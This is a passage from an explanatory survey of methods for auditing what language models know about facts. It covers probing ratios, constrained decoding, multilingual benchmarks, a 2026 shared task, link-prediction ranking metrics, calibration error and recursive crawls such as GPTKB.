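KaRR = √( P(*o* | *s*, *r*) / P(*o* | *s*) × P(*o* | *s*, *r*) / P(*o* | *r*) ),

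where P(*o* | *s*) is an average over other relations and P(*o* | *r*) an average over other subjects. Suppose a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.40 as Marie Curie's birthplace, 0.10 on average in other sentences about her and 0.01 on average as other people's birthplace. The ratios are 4 and 40, and KaRR is √160, or about 12.6. A model that calls everyone a French speaker gets a second ratio of 1, so the habit earns it nothing.

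KaRR does not detect guesses based on names, because an Italian-sounding name also raises the probability of "Rome" above its average. The ratio can also be large when the model would almost never give the answer. For example, a probability of 0.001 is a hundred times an average of 0.00001. An auditor should therefore report the probability alongside the ratio.

Another solution is to leave out the written question. Adolphs and colleagues tried prompts such as "Tisza → river", followed by "Rodmarton →", and BERT-large gave "village" the highest probability, 21.4%. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a full method. The prompt is a long list of subjects and their objects, such as physicists and their years of birth, and ends with a subject whose object is missing. This avoids the need to choose a phrasing, and the same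 format works for every relation. However, the model has to work out the relation from the list, and the list can still hint at which answers are common.

### Restricting the model to permitted answers

Strict comparison with a reference answer rejects "PSG" when the reference has "Paris Saint-Germain FC", and it rejects a correct name inside a longer sentence. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) prevent these mismatches by letting the model write only names from a list. This repair has the most detailed recent results.

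For each question, the software collects every object that the graph records for the relation, such as every team anyone has played for, and gives each one a single standard name. It arranges the names in a tree that branches wherever two names diverge. The model's weights stay the same, but as the model writes, it can choose only tokens that continue along some branch. After finishing a name, it can stop or add another.

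YAGO-QA has 19,137 questions about 50 relations. It uses YAGO because of the errors in Wikidata. Each model's score is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are. Another test used a much longer list of 3.6 million entities, which was the same for every question.

| F1 on YAGO-QA | No restriction | Any of 3.6 million entities | Only objects of the relation |
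|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |

Always answering with the most common object scores only 5.1%, so crude guessing explains little of this effect. The effect was even larger on KAMEL, where Llama-3.1-70B went from 8.7% to 32.0%.

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models know, but the middle column suggests a more cautious reading. The long list standardizes the names but gives the model little help with the answer, and with it the 70-billion-parameter model gained only 3.5 points. Narrowing the list to objects of the right relation added another 10.2 points, but this rules out many wrong answers and makes the question more like multiple choice. The smaller model gained more from the long list (8.3 points) than from narrowing it (3.9).

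The restriction can also hide the false beliefs an auditor is looking for. When asked for the language of the Indian television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the unrestricted model answered "Punjabi". Under the restriction it answered "Hindi", which is correct, so the restriction changed the answer itself and not just its spelling. Users would have seen "Punjabi". The restricted answer is still useful as a second measurement.

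The method requires control over each token, which outsiders rarely have with commercial models. They can put the list into the prompt instead. This worked nearly as well for Llama-3.1-8B on relations with short enough lists, but for several smaller models it was worse than giving no list.

### Testing in other languages

Translating the questions introduces more wording errors. MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages, combines sentence patterns and names that were translated separately. The results are often ungrammatical in languages where words change form to agree with each other. For example, the Russian question about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya uses the masculine form of "was born" instead of the feminine.

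*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) compared these questions with whole sentences that Google Translate translated from English. The model, Llama-2-7B, had to rank the right answer above up to 50 wrong answers of the same type.

| Language | Assembled from parts | Whole sentence translated |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
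| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% |

Scores in the table are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each language has a different set of facts. Croatian's high score does not mean that the model knows more in Croatian than in Russian.

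The Czech pattern for "the capital of X is Y" mistakenly used *kapitál*, which means money. With the correct term, the model's success at naming a country's capital rose from 52% to 89%, while its success at naming the country from its capital rose only from 79% to 83%. Researchers have often found that models recall a fact in one direction but not the other, so the low score caused by the mistranslation could easily have been mistaken for another example of this.

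Grammar explains only part of the improvement. Google Translate sometimes added a clarification, such as that "The Pianist" is a film, which can help the model find the answer. When Semenov and Sennrich had ChatGPT translate the sentences with fixed names, which left less room for such additions, the gains shrank to 3.6 points for Czech and 3.3 for Russian, and the Croatian score fell by more than five points. A low score in one language may therefore be due more to the questions than to the model, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

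### Complete entries: the 2026 shared task

In the current form of targeted probing, a model must list everything that belongs in a graph under a given subject and relation. AKBC (2026), a workshop on automated knowledge base construction, ran such a competition with six relations and 475 test questions. Some questions have one answer, some have hundreds, and nearly 20% have none. Mauritius, for example, has no land borders. Teams could use any openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, but they could not use search or train the models further. The previous edition, LM-KBC's *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), required every team to use Qwen3-8B, so differences in score came only from the method, whereas in 2026 they can also come from the choice of model.

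Along the way, the organizers had to correct their test's expected answers to match the facts as of 1 July 2026 and give 51 ambiguous subjects clearer names.

For each question, the score is

F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (answers given + answers in the reference).

If the reference is empty, an empty answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. The overall score is the average over all questions. Maksim Silchenko's system won. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes the system that came third, and *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes another entry.

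| Relation | Khalil and Mourad | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Area, within 5% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| City of death | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Winners of an award | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Capacity of a venue, within 5% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| All questions | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The organizers' baseline, built on Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.30. A program that always returned an empty answer would score nearly 0.20. The city-of-death figures look weaker still, because about 40% of those people are alive, so always answering "none" would earn about 0.40. If Khalil and Mourad's system got all the living people right, it named the correct city for fewer than a third of the dead.

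REAP uses Mistral-Small-24B and gives it a separate procedure for each relation. For borders, the model goes through a country's eastern, western, southern and northern edges in turn. For awards, it answers several times about different periods. For companies and people, it first decides whether any answer exists. Without this step, the score on the validation questions, a practice set, fell from 0.65 to 0.57. With a direct question and no reasoning, the overall score was 0.43, and the borders score fell from 0.98 to 0.27, although the model had evidently learned most of the borders. Seven years after LAMA, the way of asking can still change a score by more than 20 points. Bui and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the difficulty of recalling facts while also producing the required format.

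Khalil and Mourad returned to unfinished sentences similar to LAMA's. Their prompt gives the areas of several lakes and ends "The total area of Vygozero is". They sampled 64 to 256 continuations for each question and kept the answers that recurred often enough. They used the base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which was trained only to continue text. Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat assistant by training it further on following requests. The tuned version, asked through its chat interface with a more elaborate procedure, scored 0.57 overall, compared with 0.68 for the base model.

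Changing the prompt did not close the gap. When Khalil and Mourad changed only the weights, tuning lowered the score by 0.085 for two sizes of Gemma 3 and by 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo, but did not lower it for the older Gemma 2. The loss therefore depends on how a developer tunes the model. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) had already found lower recall in the tuned versions of three earlier model families.

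Over 8 to 12 samples per wording, the base model gave the correct area at least once for 95% of the places, and the tuned model for only 69%. Khalil and Mourad take this as evidence that the tuned model forgot facts. But tuning may also make a model repeat its most likely answer, and a model may still store a fact that never appears in a dozen samples, as Gekhman and colleagues' probe results suggest. Asking the tuned model to verify the missing areas would help to distinguish facts it has forgotten from facts it stores but doesn't output.

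The size limit excludes the leading commercial models from this competition, so its scores provide little evidence about them. But for any model, it matters whether the base or the tuned version is tested. Most people use the tuned version, so an auditor who wants to know what answers users will get from a product has to test that one, even if the base model would recall more.

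## Scoring a model by how it ranks answers

Under LAMA's main score, a model that ranks the right word second scores the same as one that ranks it last. Petroni and colleagues also reported scores that separate these cases, using measures from research on filling gaps in knowledge graphs.

### From a hidden answer to a score

The gaps can be large. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, cite estimates that more than 66% of the people in DBpedia and in Freebase, a large graph that has since closed, had no recorded birthplace. **Link prediction** is the task of filling such gaps. To test a program on it, researchers hide part of a triple they already have:

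1. They take a triple that was not in the program's training data, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), and remove "Warsaw".
2. The program gives every entity in the graph a score as the missing object.
3. They sort the entities by score and record Warsaw's rank.
4. They usually repeat the test with the subject hidden: (?, place of birth, Warsaw).

Traditional programs calculate the scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that they learn for each entity and relation from the graph alone. TransE, an early method that people still use, scores a triple as

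−‖*h* + *r* − *t*‖,

where *h*, *r* and *t* are the lists for the subject, relation and object, and the bars stand for distance. The score is highest when adding the list for "place of birth" to Curie's list gives a result close to Warsaw's.

Two figures usually summarize the ranks:

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = the average of 1 ÷ rank over all questions.
- Hits@*k* = the share of questions whose hidden answer ranks *k*th or better.

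Suppose the hidden answers to three questions are ranked first, third and tenth. The MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 1/10) ÷ 3 = 0.478. Hits@1 is one third, Hits@3 is two thirds and Hits@10 is 1. Only one of the program's three top answers was correct, so the MRR is not the share of questions it got right. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Falling from first to second place lowers a question's score by 0.5, while falling from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01.

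Ranks need a correction when a question has several right answers. Yann LeCun is a citizen of both France and the United States. If the hidden answer for his citizenship is "United States", a program that ranks France first and the United States second has made no mistake, but the rank is 2. In filtered ranking, researchers remove the other correct answers before counting, so the rank becomes 1. They can only remove answers that the graph lists, so a correct answer missing from the graph can still lower the score.

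Petroni and colleagues applied this procedure to language models, ranking words instead of entities, on the assumption that a model with more factual knowledge ranks true words higher. Their "precision at *k*" is the same measure as Hits@*k*, and they also filtered out other valid objects. Scores depend heavily on *k*. On the SQuAD questions, BERT-large ranked the right word first 17.4% of the time and in its top ten 57.1% of the time. Researchers still score models in a similar way. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) turns 28,108 Wikidata triples into questions with answer options, and counts a fact as memorized if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

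Most names have more than one token. A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.5 each give 0.125, and long names are at a disadvantage. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tried taking the *n*th root for a name of *n* tokens, which would turn 0.125 back into 0.5. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, a comparison of methods for improving recall, ranked only the first token because the rest were nearly certain once the first was given. Ranking this way can't distinguish San Jose from San Francisco, and they had to exclude wrong answers for which the correct answer's first token already ranked first.

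If an auditor can't see a commercial model's probabilities, they can ask it for an ordered list of candidates. An answer missing from the list conventionally gets a reciprocal rank of zero. The order may also reflect something other than knowledge. According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), language models often don't use their own numerical knowledge when they compare entities, for example by population. The study tests whether they rely instead on cues such as an entity's popularity and which entity the question mentions first.

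### Test answers that leak into training

Link prediction is supposed to test whether a program can work out facts it hasn't seen. For several years, two of the most popular test sets did this badly. One of them, FB15k, a part of Freebase, often had the same fact in its training and test data, written in opposite directions. If the training data contains (Alden B. Dow, designed, Conner House), a program can answer (Conner House, architect, ?) by reversing the triple. *LineaRE* (2020) calculates that 70% of FB15k's test triples follow from a single training triple that links the same two entities in the opposite direction.

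Toutanova and Chen pointed out the problem in 2015 and made a replacement, FB15k-237, which keeps 237 of the 1,345 relations and no inverse pairs, but other researchers kept using FB15k. Dettmers and colleagues then wrote a simple program that only detected inverse relations and flipped triples. It matched the best systems of the time on both FB15k and WN18, a test set from the dictionary database WordNet. They replaced WN18 with WN18RR, which has a smaller fault. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that 212 entities in the WN18RR test set never occur in the training data, so a program that learns only from the graph cannot reasonably predict about 6.7% of the test facts.

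Removing inverse triples doesn't fully hide the test answers from a language model. The hidden fact may appear as an ordinary sentence in the model's training data, such as Wikipedia. The answer may also appear in the entity descriptions that many systems add to the question. *DuetGraph* (2025) estimates that BERT had memorized over 70% of the entity descriptions in WN18RR. This doesn't show that BERT had memorized the test triples, but some of the descriptions contain the answer.

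Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023), in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, tried to separate recall from inference. They kept each graph's structure but shuffled the entities' names or replaced them with random strings, so that what a model had read about an entity such as Warsaw would not help. They then trained language models on the altered graphs, starting from either pretrained or random weights. On Wikidata5m, a graph with 4.6 million entities, pretraining gave a significant advantage only when names and descriptions were unchanged, which suggests the advantage came from recall. On the smaller graphs, some models still benefited from pretraining after the renaming, perhaps because they were better at reading the descriptions. In WN18RR, one of the smaller graphs, about 15% of the test answers appeared in the description of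 the entity in the question.

They also gave Llama-2-13B and another chat model of that size 100 candidates per question, without training them on the altered graph. Changing the names sharply lowered the scores. Sakai and colleagues conclude that these models rely on what they learned earlier, but this part of the experiment is weak evidence because the models could not tell which name now stood for which entity. Even a model with excellent inference would have failed.

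Recent link prediction scores for language models are much higher than older ones. In 2017, Dettmers and colleagues' system reached an MRR of 0.32 on FB15k-237. A system in *Beyond Prefixes* (2025) that combines a language model with evidence retrieved from the graph reaches 0.488, and 0.621 on WN18RR. The 2025 scores don't measure parametric knowledge, because the model can use the graph. Without the graph, GPT-5-mini did less well in *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs via LLM Planning* (2025), with a hit rate of 0.56 on questions that need only one triple. For a large share of all test questions, its top 50 candidates included no correct answer, although they were of a plausible kind.

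Whether recall counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. *Dual-Path LLM Reasoning for Multimodal Few-Shot Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) credits a language model's prior knowledge with improving predictions where the graph has little information. Sakai and colleagues would keep such knowledge out of the test. *Integrate Temporal Graph Learning into LLM-based Temporal Knowledge Graph Model* (2025) excludes it by testing Llama 2 only on political events from after the model's training data ended. That would defeat the purpose of an audit, which is meant to find out what the model absorbed in training. But an auditor would be wrong to report a recalled fact as evidence of reasoning.

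Training a model on a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model can state it. Joo and colleagues collected 1,303 facts for which a supporting sentence appears word for word in the public training data of OLMo2, an open model. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 47% of the questions about these facts correctly, and the 32-billion-parameter version answered 63%.

### What a rank leaves out

A rank shows which answers a model prefers to which others. It does not show whether the model would assert any of them. Suppose an auditor asks two models who designed the Conner House, and they give the leading candidates these probabilities:

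| Candidate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Goff | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Frank Lloyd Wright | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Alden B. Dow (correct) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Everyone else together | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Both models rank Dow third, so both get a reciprocal rank of 1/3 and count as successes under Hits@3. But model A will name Goff nearly every time, and may well falsely believe that Goff designed the house. Model B has almost no preference among the three architects. If the auditor samples model B's answers in proportion to these probabilities, about one in ten will be Dow and about two in three will be someone outside the top three. Attributing the belief about Goff to model B would be a poor description, although its ranks are the same as model A's.

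The same happens with correct answers. "Dow" would rank first at a probability of 0.95, and also at 0.05 if every other candidate had less. Some candidate always comes first, even for a question about a building that doesn't exist, so ranking gives the auditor an answer even when the model has no information.

The correct answer's rank can also change while the model still answers wrongly. Joo and colleagues applied six methods meant to help a model recall facts, and looked at questions that the model got wrong both with and without each method. Three of the methods, which adjust the model's activations or output probabilities, changed the rank of the correct first token in about two thirds of these cases. On average, the rank fell more often than it rose.

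Another method, GenRead, has the model write a background passage before it answers. This raised accuracy in all six models, by 3 to 9 percentage points. But on the questions a model still got wrong, the first token of the correct answer fell in rank in 75% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The model may have put a wrong answer into its own passage and then relied on it. Judged only by ranks on the failed questions, GenRead would look harmful, even though it gives users more correct answers.

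### Calibration

An auditor who uses a probability as evidence of belief has to know how far to trust it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. Ranking measures don't test this. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (Safavi, Koutra and Meij, 2020) illustrates this with a made-up program that scores India at 0.91, the USA at 0.04 and jazz music at 0.02 as Beyoncé's citizenship. Its reciprocal rank is still a respectable 1/2, because the USA comes second.

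The usual measure is **expected calibration error** (ECE). The auditor sorts predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b*, *N* is the total, and the other terms are the bin's share of correct predictions and its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Zero is best, but a low ECE doesn't make confidence informative. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, and its confidence gives no clue as to which answers are wrong.

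Safavi and colleagues tested four embedding programs, first under the closed-world assumption, which counts every triple absent from the graph as false. They hid the relation instead of an entity, because two entities usually have only one relation between them. One of their graphs, FB15K-Wiki, was a version of FB15k linked to Wikidata that had 773 relations and no inverse pairs. They trained each program on 80% of the triples, used 10% to correct its confidence and tested it on the rest. The correction in the table below, vector scaling, multiplies each relation's score by a fitted number and adds another before converting the scores to probabilities.

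| Program | Correct first answers, before correction | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 84.9% | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| TransH | 85.0% | 0.177 | 0.031 |
| DistMult | 81.9% | 0.104 | 0.018 |
| ComplEx | 88.4% | 0.055 | 0.024 |

TransE and TransH were right almost equally often, but their calibration errors differed by more than 60 points. TransE gave nearly the same score to every relation, so its average confidence was about 5%, even though 85% of its first answers were correct. The correction nearly removed the calibration error for all four programs.

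The correction worked much less well on facts outside the graph. In a second experiment, Safavi and colleagues kept a program's first answer only if the program's confidence was at least 80% and the resulting triple was not in FB15K-Wiki. They turned 1,152 such triples into sentences, and five people judged each one using Wikidata or Wikipedia. Before correction, only DistMult and ComplEx made predictions at this confidence level, and 29.5% of them were true, for an ECE of 0.548. After correction, all four programs made such predictions, and 54.9% were true, for an ECE of 0.296. One corrected prediction, with 95.8% confidence, used an architecture relation to link the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto to the video game *Mario & Sonic at the Olympic Games*.

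Safavi and colleagues conclude that the programs were overconfident even after correction. They note that every question in the first experiment had at least one right answer, which was not guaranteed in the second, and that choosing triples differently might have changed the results. The way they chose triples probably accounts for part of the error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated program makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence. Ninety are true, and the graph contains 80 of those. Removing those 80 leaves 20 predictions, of which only 10 are true, so the program looks badly overconfident.

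An auditor of a language model has the same difficulty with statements the graph leaves undecided, because the graph has already confirmed many of the true ones. Confidence that is accurate for statements the graph covers may be far too high for the rest, and the auditor can only find out how much too high by having people judge a sample of them. The auditor should also check calibration separately for each relation. The four programs had errors below 4% on the relation between a language and the countries where it is spoken, but above 10% on the relation between a place and another it contains, although the second was about 15 times as common in the data.

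The programs in these experiments learned only from a graph, so their error rates don't carry over to language models, but language models' confidence scores need correction too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes language models' raw confidence as often unreliable and lists several standard corrections that an auditor could fit on facts kept out of the audit. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number. It leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can greatly improve calibration without affecting MRR.

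Well-calibrated confidence can also help people who check facts. Safavi and colleagues had 428 people complete triples about writers by choosing among five relations, and showed about half of them a program's corrected confidence in each option. Those who saw it chose correctly 91.8% of the time and took about 32 seconds per triple, compared with 89.8% and 37 seconds for the others. They evidently didn't just follow the program, since its first choice was right for only 62.7% of the triples.

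### What to record beside the rank

An auditor who ranks answers should also record the probabilities of the knowledge graph's answer and the top-ranked answer, adding together the probabilities of different names for the same thing. Otherwise "Alden Dow" and "Alden B. Dow" split the probability between them, and each looks less likely than it should. The auditor should also state whether the probabilities are raw or corrected and, if corrected, which facts were used for the correction.

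The auditor should also ask the question in a form that allows **abstention**, because a list of candidates rarely includes "I don't know". The auditor should then count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a Wikidata-based test of 25 models, awards points for both correct facts and abstentions and adds them into one accuracy score, so the score alone doesn't show how much a model knew.

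Finally, the auditor should record a **true-or-false judgment** on the correct answer and on several wrong ones. The same check can reveal facts that a model can label as true but does not state. Link prediction researchers treat this as a separate task called triple classification, and *Beyond Prefixes* reports results for both tasks. The judgment adds information because probabilities over a list of answers sum to 1. A model that has learned both of LeCun's citizenships cannot give both France and the United States 95%, but it can label both true when asked about each separately.

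For the Conner House, the auditor would ask both models whether Goff designed it and whether Dow did. If model A accepts Goff, rejects Dow and never abstains, the auditor has good reason to investigate a false belief. If model B usually answers that it doesn't know and accepts neither architect, its third-place ranking of Dow reflects a gap in its knowledge rather than a belief about who designed the house.

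## Letting the model state what it knows

Targeted probing and ranking both suffer from **availability bias** because they begin with an auditor choosing the questions. An auditor who asks a model to name the architect of the Conner House, for example, has already decided that the house and its architect are worth asking about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took the term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used it in 1973 for people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

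Adding more questions doesn't remove the bias if they all come from the same source. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for everything it could state about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. More than 10 of its 41 triples had no match in Wikidata. One of those gave the number of Bush's children and was off by one. An auditor who took every question about Bush from Wikidata would have missed that error. The model also produced 24,000 statements about hobbies, a relation that Hu and colleagues did not find in Wikidata.

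The alternative is open extraction, in which the auditor names an entity, asks the model to state whatever facts it can about it, and records the answer as triples. If the auditor then asks about the entities in those triples, the model's answers determine which subjects come next.

### The recursive algorithm

The procedure resembles the way a search engine explores the web by following links:

1. Choose a first entity, called the seed, and put it in a queue.
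2. Take the next entity from the queue and prompt the model for all the triples it can give with that entity as the subject.
3. Pick out the objects that are named entities, such as people, places, organizations and works of art. Leave out dates, numbers and descriptive phrases.
4. Add each of these entities to the queue unless it has been there before.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty or the budget runs out.

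Hu and colleagues used Vannevar Bush as their seed. His triples led to MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. They worked through everything in the queue that was one step from Bush, then everything two steps away, and so on.

Step 3 keeps the crawl from drifting into translations and facts about words. This happened in early attempts because almost any phrase can be the object of a triple. Existing software for recognizing names is designed for whole sentences and did badly on isolated phrases, so Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to separate names from other phrases.

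The prompt in step 2 includes the instruction "If you don't know the subject, return an empty list." This matters because an invented fact can put an invented entity in the queue, and the model may then invent facts about that entity too. Hu and colleagues asked the model about 5.8 million entities and got triples for only half of them. The prompt also calls for an empty list if the subject is not a named entity, so an empty list doesn't always mean that the model failed to recognize the name.

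Another instruction tells the model to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. The number of triples hardly varied between famous and obscure subjects without this instruction. When it was included, 860,000 entities had 10 triples, 66,000 had 50, and most of the others were close to one of these numbers. The prompt therefore largely determines the length of an entry, so an auditor shouldn't use length to measure how much the model knows about a subject.

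### From LMCRAWL to GPTKB 2.0

The method goes back to LMCRAWL, which Cohen, Geva and colleagues tested on a version of GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023). LMCRAWL first prompts the model for the relations that apply to an entity, then for the objects of each relation. To teach GPT-3 to decline, Cohen and colleagues looked for facts it got wrong. If it named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, for example, they could add that question to the prompt with the answer "Don't know". Half of the ten sample questions in the prompt had this answer. LMCRAWL also tries several names for the entity and several wordings of the relation, and keeps an object only if at least two wordings produce it.

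On 100 test entities, these measures raised the share of correct facts from 54.6% to 83.3% when the crawl covered only the seed, and from 43.4% to 82.0% when it also covered the entities one step away. For 20 very famous entities, the share was about 91%.

Teaching GPT-3 to decline also kept the crawl from finding many correct facts that the model could state. In a trial with 20 other entities, two-step crawls found an average of 88 verified facts without the "Don't know" samples and 46 with them. Trying more names and wordings raised the average to 70. Part of the drop occurred because the crawl reached fewer entities. When it missed a fact in the first step, it also missed the facts that would have followed from it.

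Cohen and colleagues stopped after two steps because of the cost and because mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes. Hu and colleagues went much further when they built the GPTKB collection. They asked for relations and objects together, since asking about each relation separately would have taken too many prompts. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) built GPTKB 2.0 from GPT-5.1.

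| Collection | Model questioned | Triples | Entities | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

The first version was fast because OpenAI's service could process up to a million entities at once. GPTKB 2.0 took much longer because it also disambiguates entities during the crawl, for example by determining whether "Munich" means the city or the 2005 film. Each decision affects later ones, so the software can't make them all at once. To save money, GPT-5.1 generates the facts and a short description of each new entity, while the cheaper GPT-5-mini picks out names and identifies which entity each refers to. The prompt for each entity includes its description, so that GPT-5.1 doesn't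 generate facts about another entity with the same name.

The sizes in the table are a poor measure of how much each model knows. GPT-5.1 is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, but its collection has fewer than half as many triples. The makers ended the first two crawls after ten layers. For GPTKB 2.0, they sent GPT-5.1 about one million prompts asking for facts, so they never asked it about roughly 600,000 of the 1.6 million entities. Those 600,000 appear only as objects in other entities' triples.

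Hu and colleagues call GPTKB 2.0 an "epistemic twin" of GPT-5.1 and, elsewhere, an approximation of its factual beliefs. "Approximation" is more accurate because the collection is unfinished and mostly records one answer to one prompt about each entity.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website where users can see the path from Vannevar Bush to any fact in the collection, and the entities that the software considered when it interpreted a name. This helps an auditor find out how a strange statement entered the collection, but not where the model learned it. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) is a related project for browsing, verifying and comparing models' encyclopedic knowledge.

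### Whether a crawl ends and can be repeated

A crawl ends on its own only when the model stops naming new entities. No GPTKB crawl has reached that point, and a crawl could continue indefinitely if the model keeps inventing names. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, studied this problem with small crawls, each limited to one topic: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They told the model to return an empty list for any subject outside the topic, and ran each crawl ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1.

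All 30 crawls ended, taking two to three hours on average. The Babylon crawls found an average of 1,670 entities, the comedy crawls found 163, and the DAX crawls found 274.

Whether the Babylon crawl finished depended on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also finished it, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B had not finished after 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities, including made-up Wikidata identifiers and Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding the same syllable to a name, as in "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each addition counted as a new entity.

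Whether the crawl ended also depended on the language. With GPT-4.1-mini, it ended in seven of ten languages but not in Italian, German or French. The amount of training text does not explain the difference, because the crawls ended normally in English, Spanish and Russian, which also have plenty of text. The Italian crawl went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" and continued in the same way. A very large collection may therefore contain mostly variations and inventions.

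To see whether crawls repeat themselves, Giordano and Razniewski compared the entity names from each pair of runs using

Jaccard similarity = names in both lists ÷ names in either list.

The average similarity was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the comedy and 0.51 for the DAX. Two equally long lists with a similarity of 0.33 have half their names in common. If nearly identical names also count as matches, the share for Babylon rises to 58%. These runs used a temperature of zero, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Raising the temperature to 1 made almost no difference.

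The triples varied more than the names. The ten Babylon crawls produced 53,320 different triples; 61% appeared in only one crawl, and 1,160 appeared in all ten. The number of triples for King Hammurabi, the seed, ranged from 14 to 40. Some of this variation is only rewording, since the count treats two phrasings of one fact as different triples. Entities with many statements in Wikidata were more likely to recur than obscure ones.

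Giordano and Razniewski recommend running a crawl several times and keeping the triples that recur. Requiring a triple to appear in at least three of the ten Babylon crawls leaves 12,738 triples, about as many as a single crawl produces. This is a cheap improvement for an auditor on small topics, since all these experiments together cost about $80, but repeating GPTKB v1.5 ten times would cost over $140,000.

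The choice of starting entity had no noticeable effect on the Babylon crawls. Ten crawls from different starting entities, including the Hanging Gardens and the Akkadian language, resembled each other as much as the ten that all started from Hammurabi. Hu and colleagues expect the same for general crawls, because most well-known entities are only a few links apart. That is plausible, but the three GPTKB crawls don't test it because they all started from Vannevar Bush.

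Changing the model had surprisingly little effect on the similarity between crawls. Six Babylon crawls with three models had an average similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.33 for repeated crawls with one model. An auditor who runs one crawl on each of two models and finds different entities therefore can't assume that the models contain different knowledge.

The Babylon crawls took about 20 layers to finish, so Giordano and Razniewski suggest that a general crawl needs about 20 more layers to cover a topic fully after reaching it. The first GPTKB and v1.5 stopped at layer 10, so they probably didn't finish any topic as broad as ancient Babylon.

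### BeQu's test of twenty models

Two crawls reach different entities, which makes it hard to compare models fairly. BeQu, the benchmark that includes the Conner House, solves this by giving every model the same entities and letting it choose what to state about them. The auditor still chooses the subjects but no longer writes the questions.

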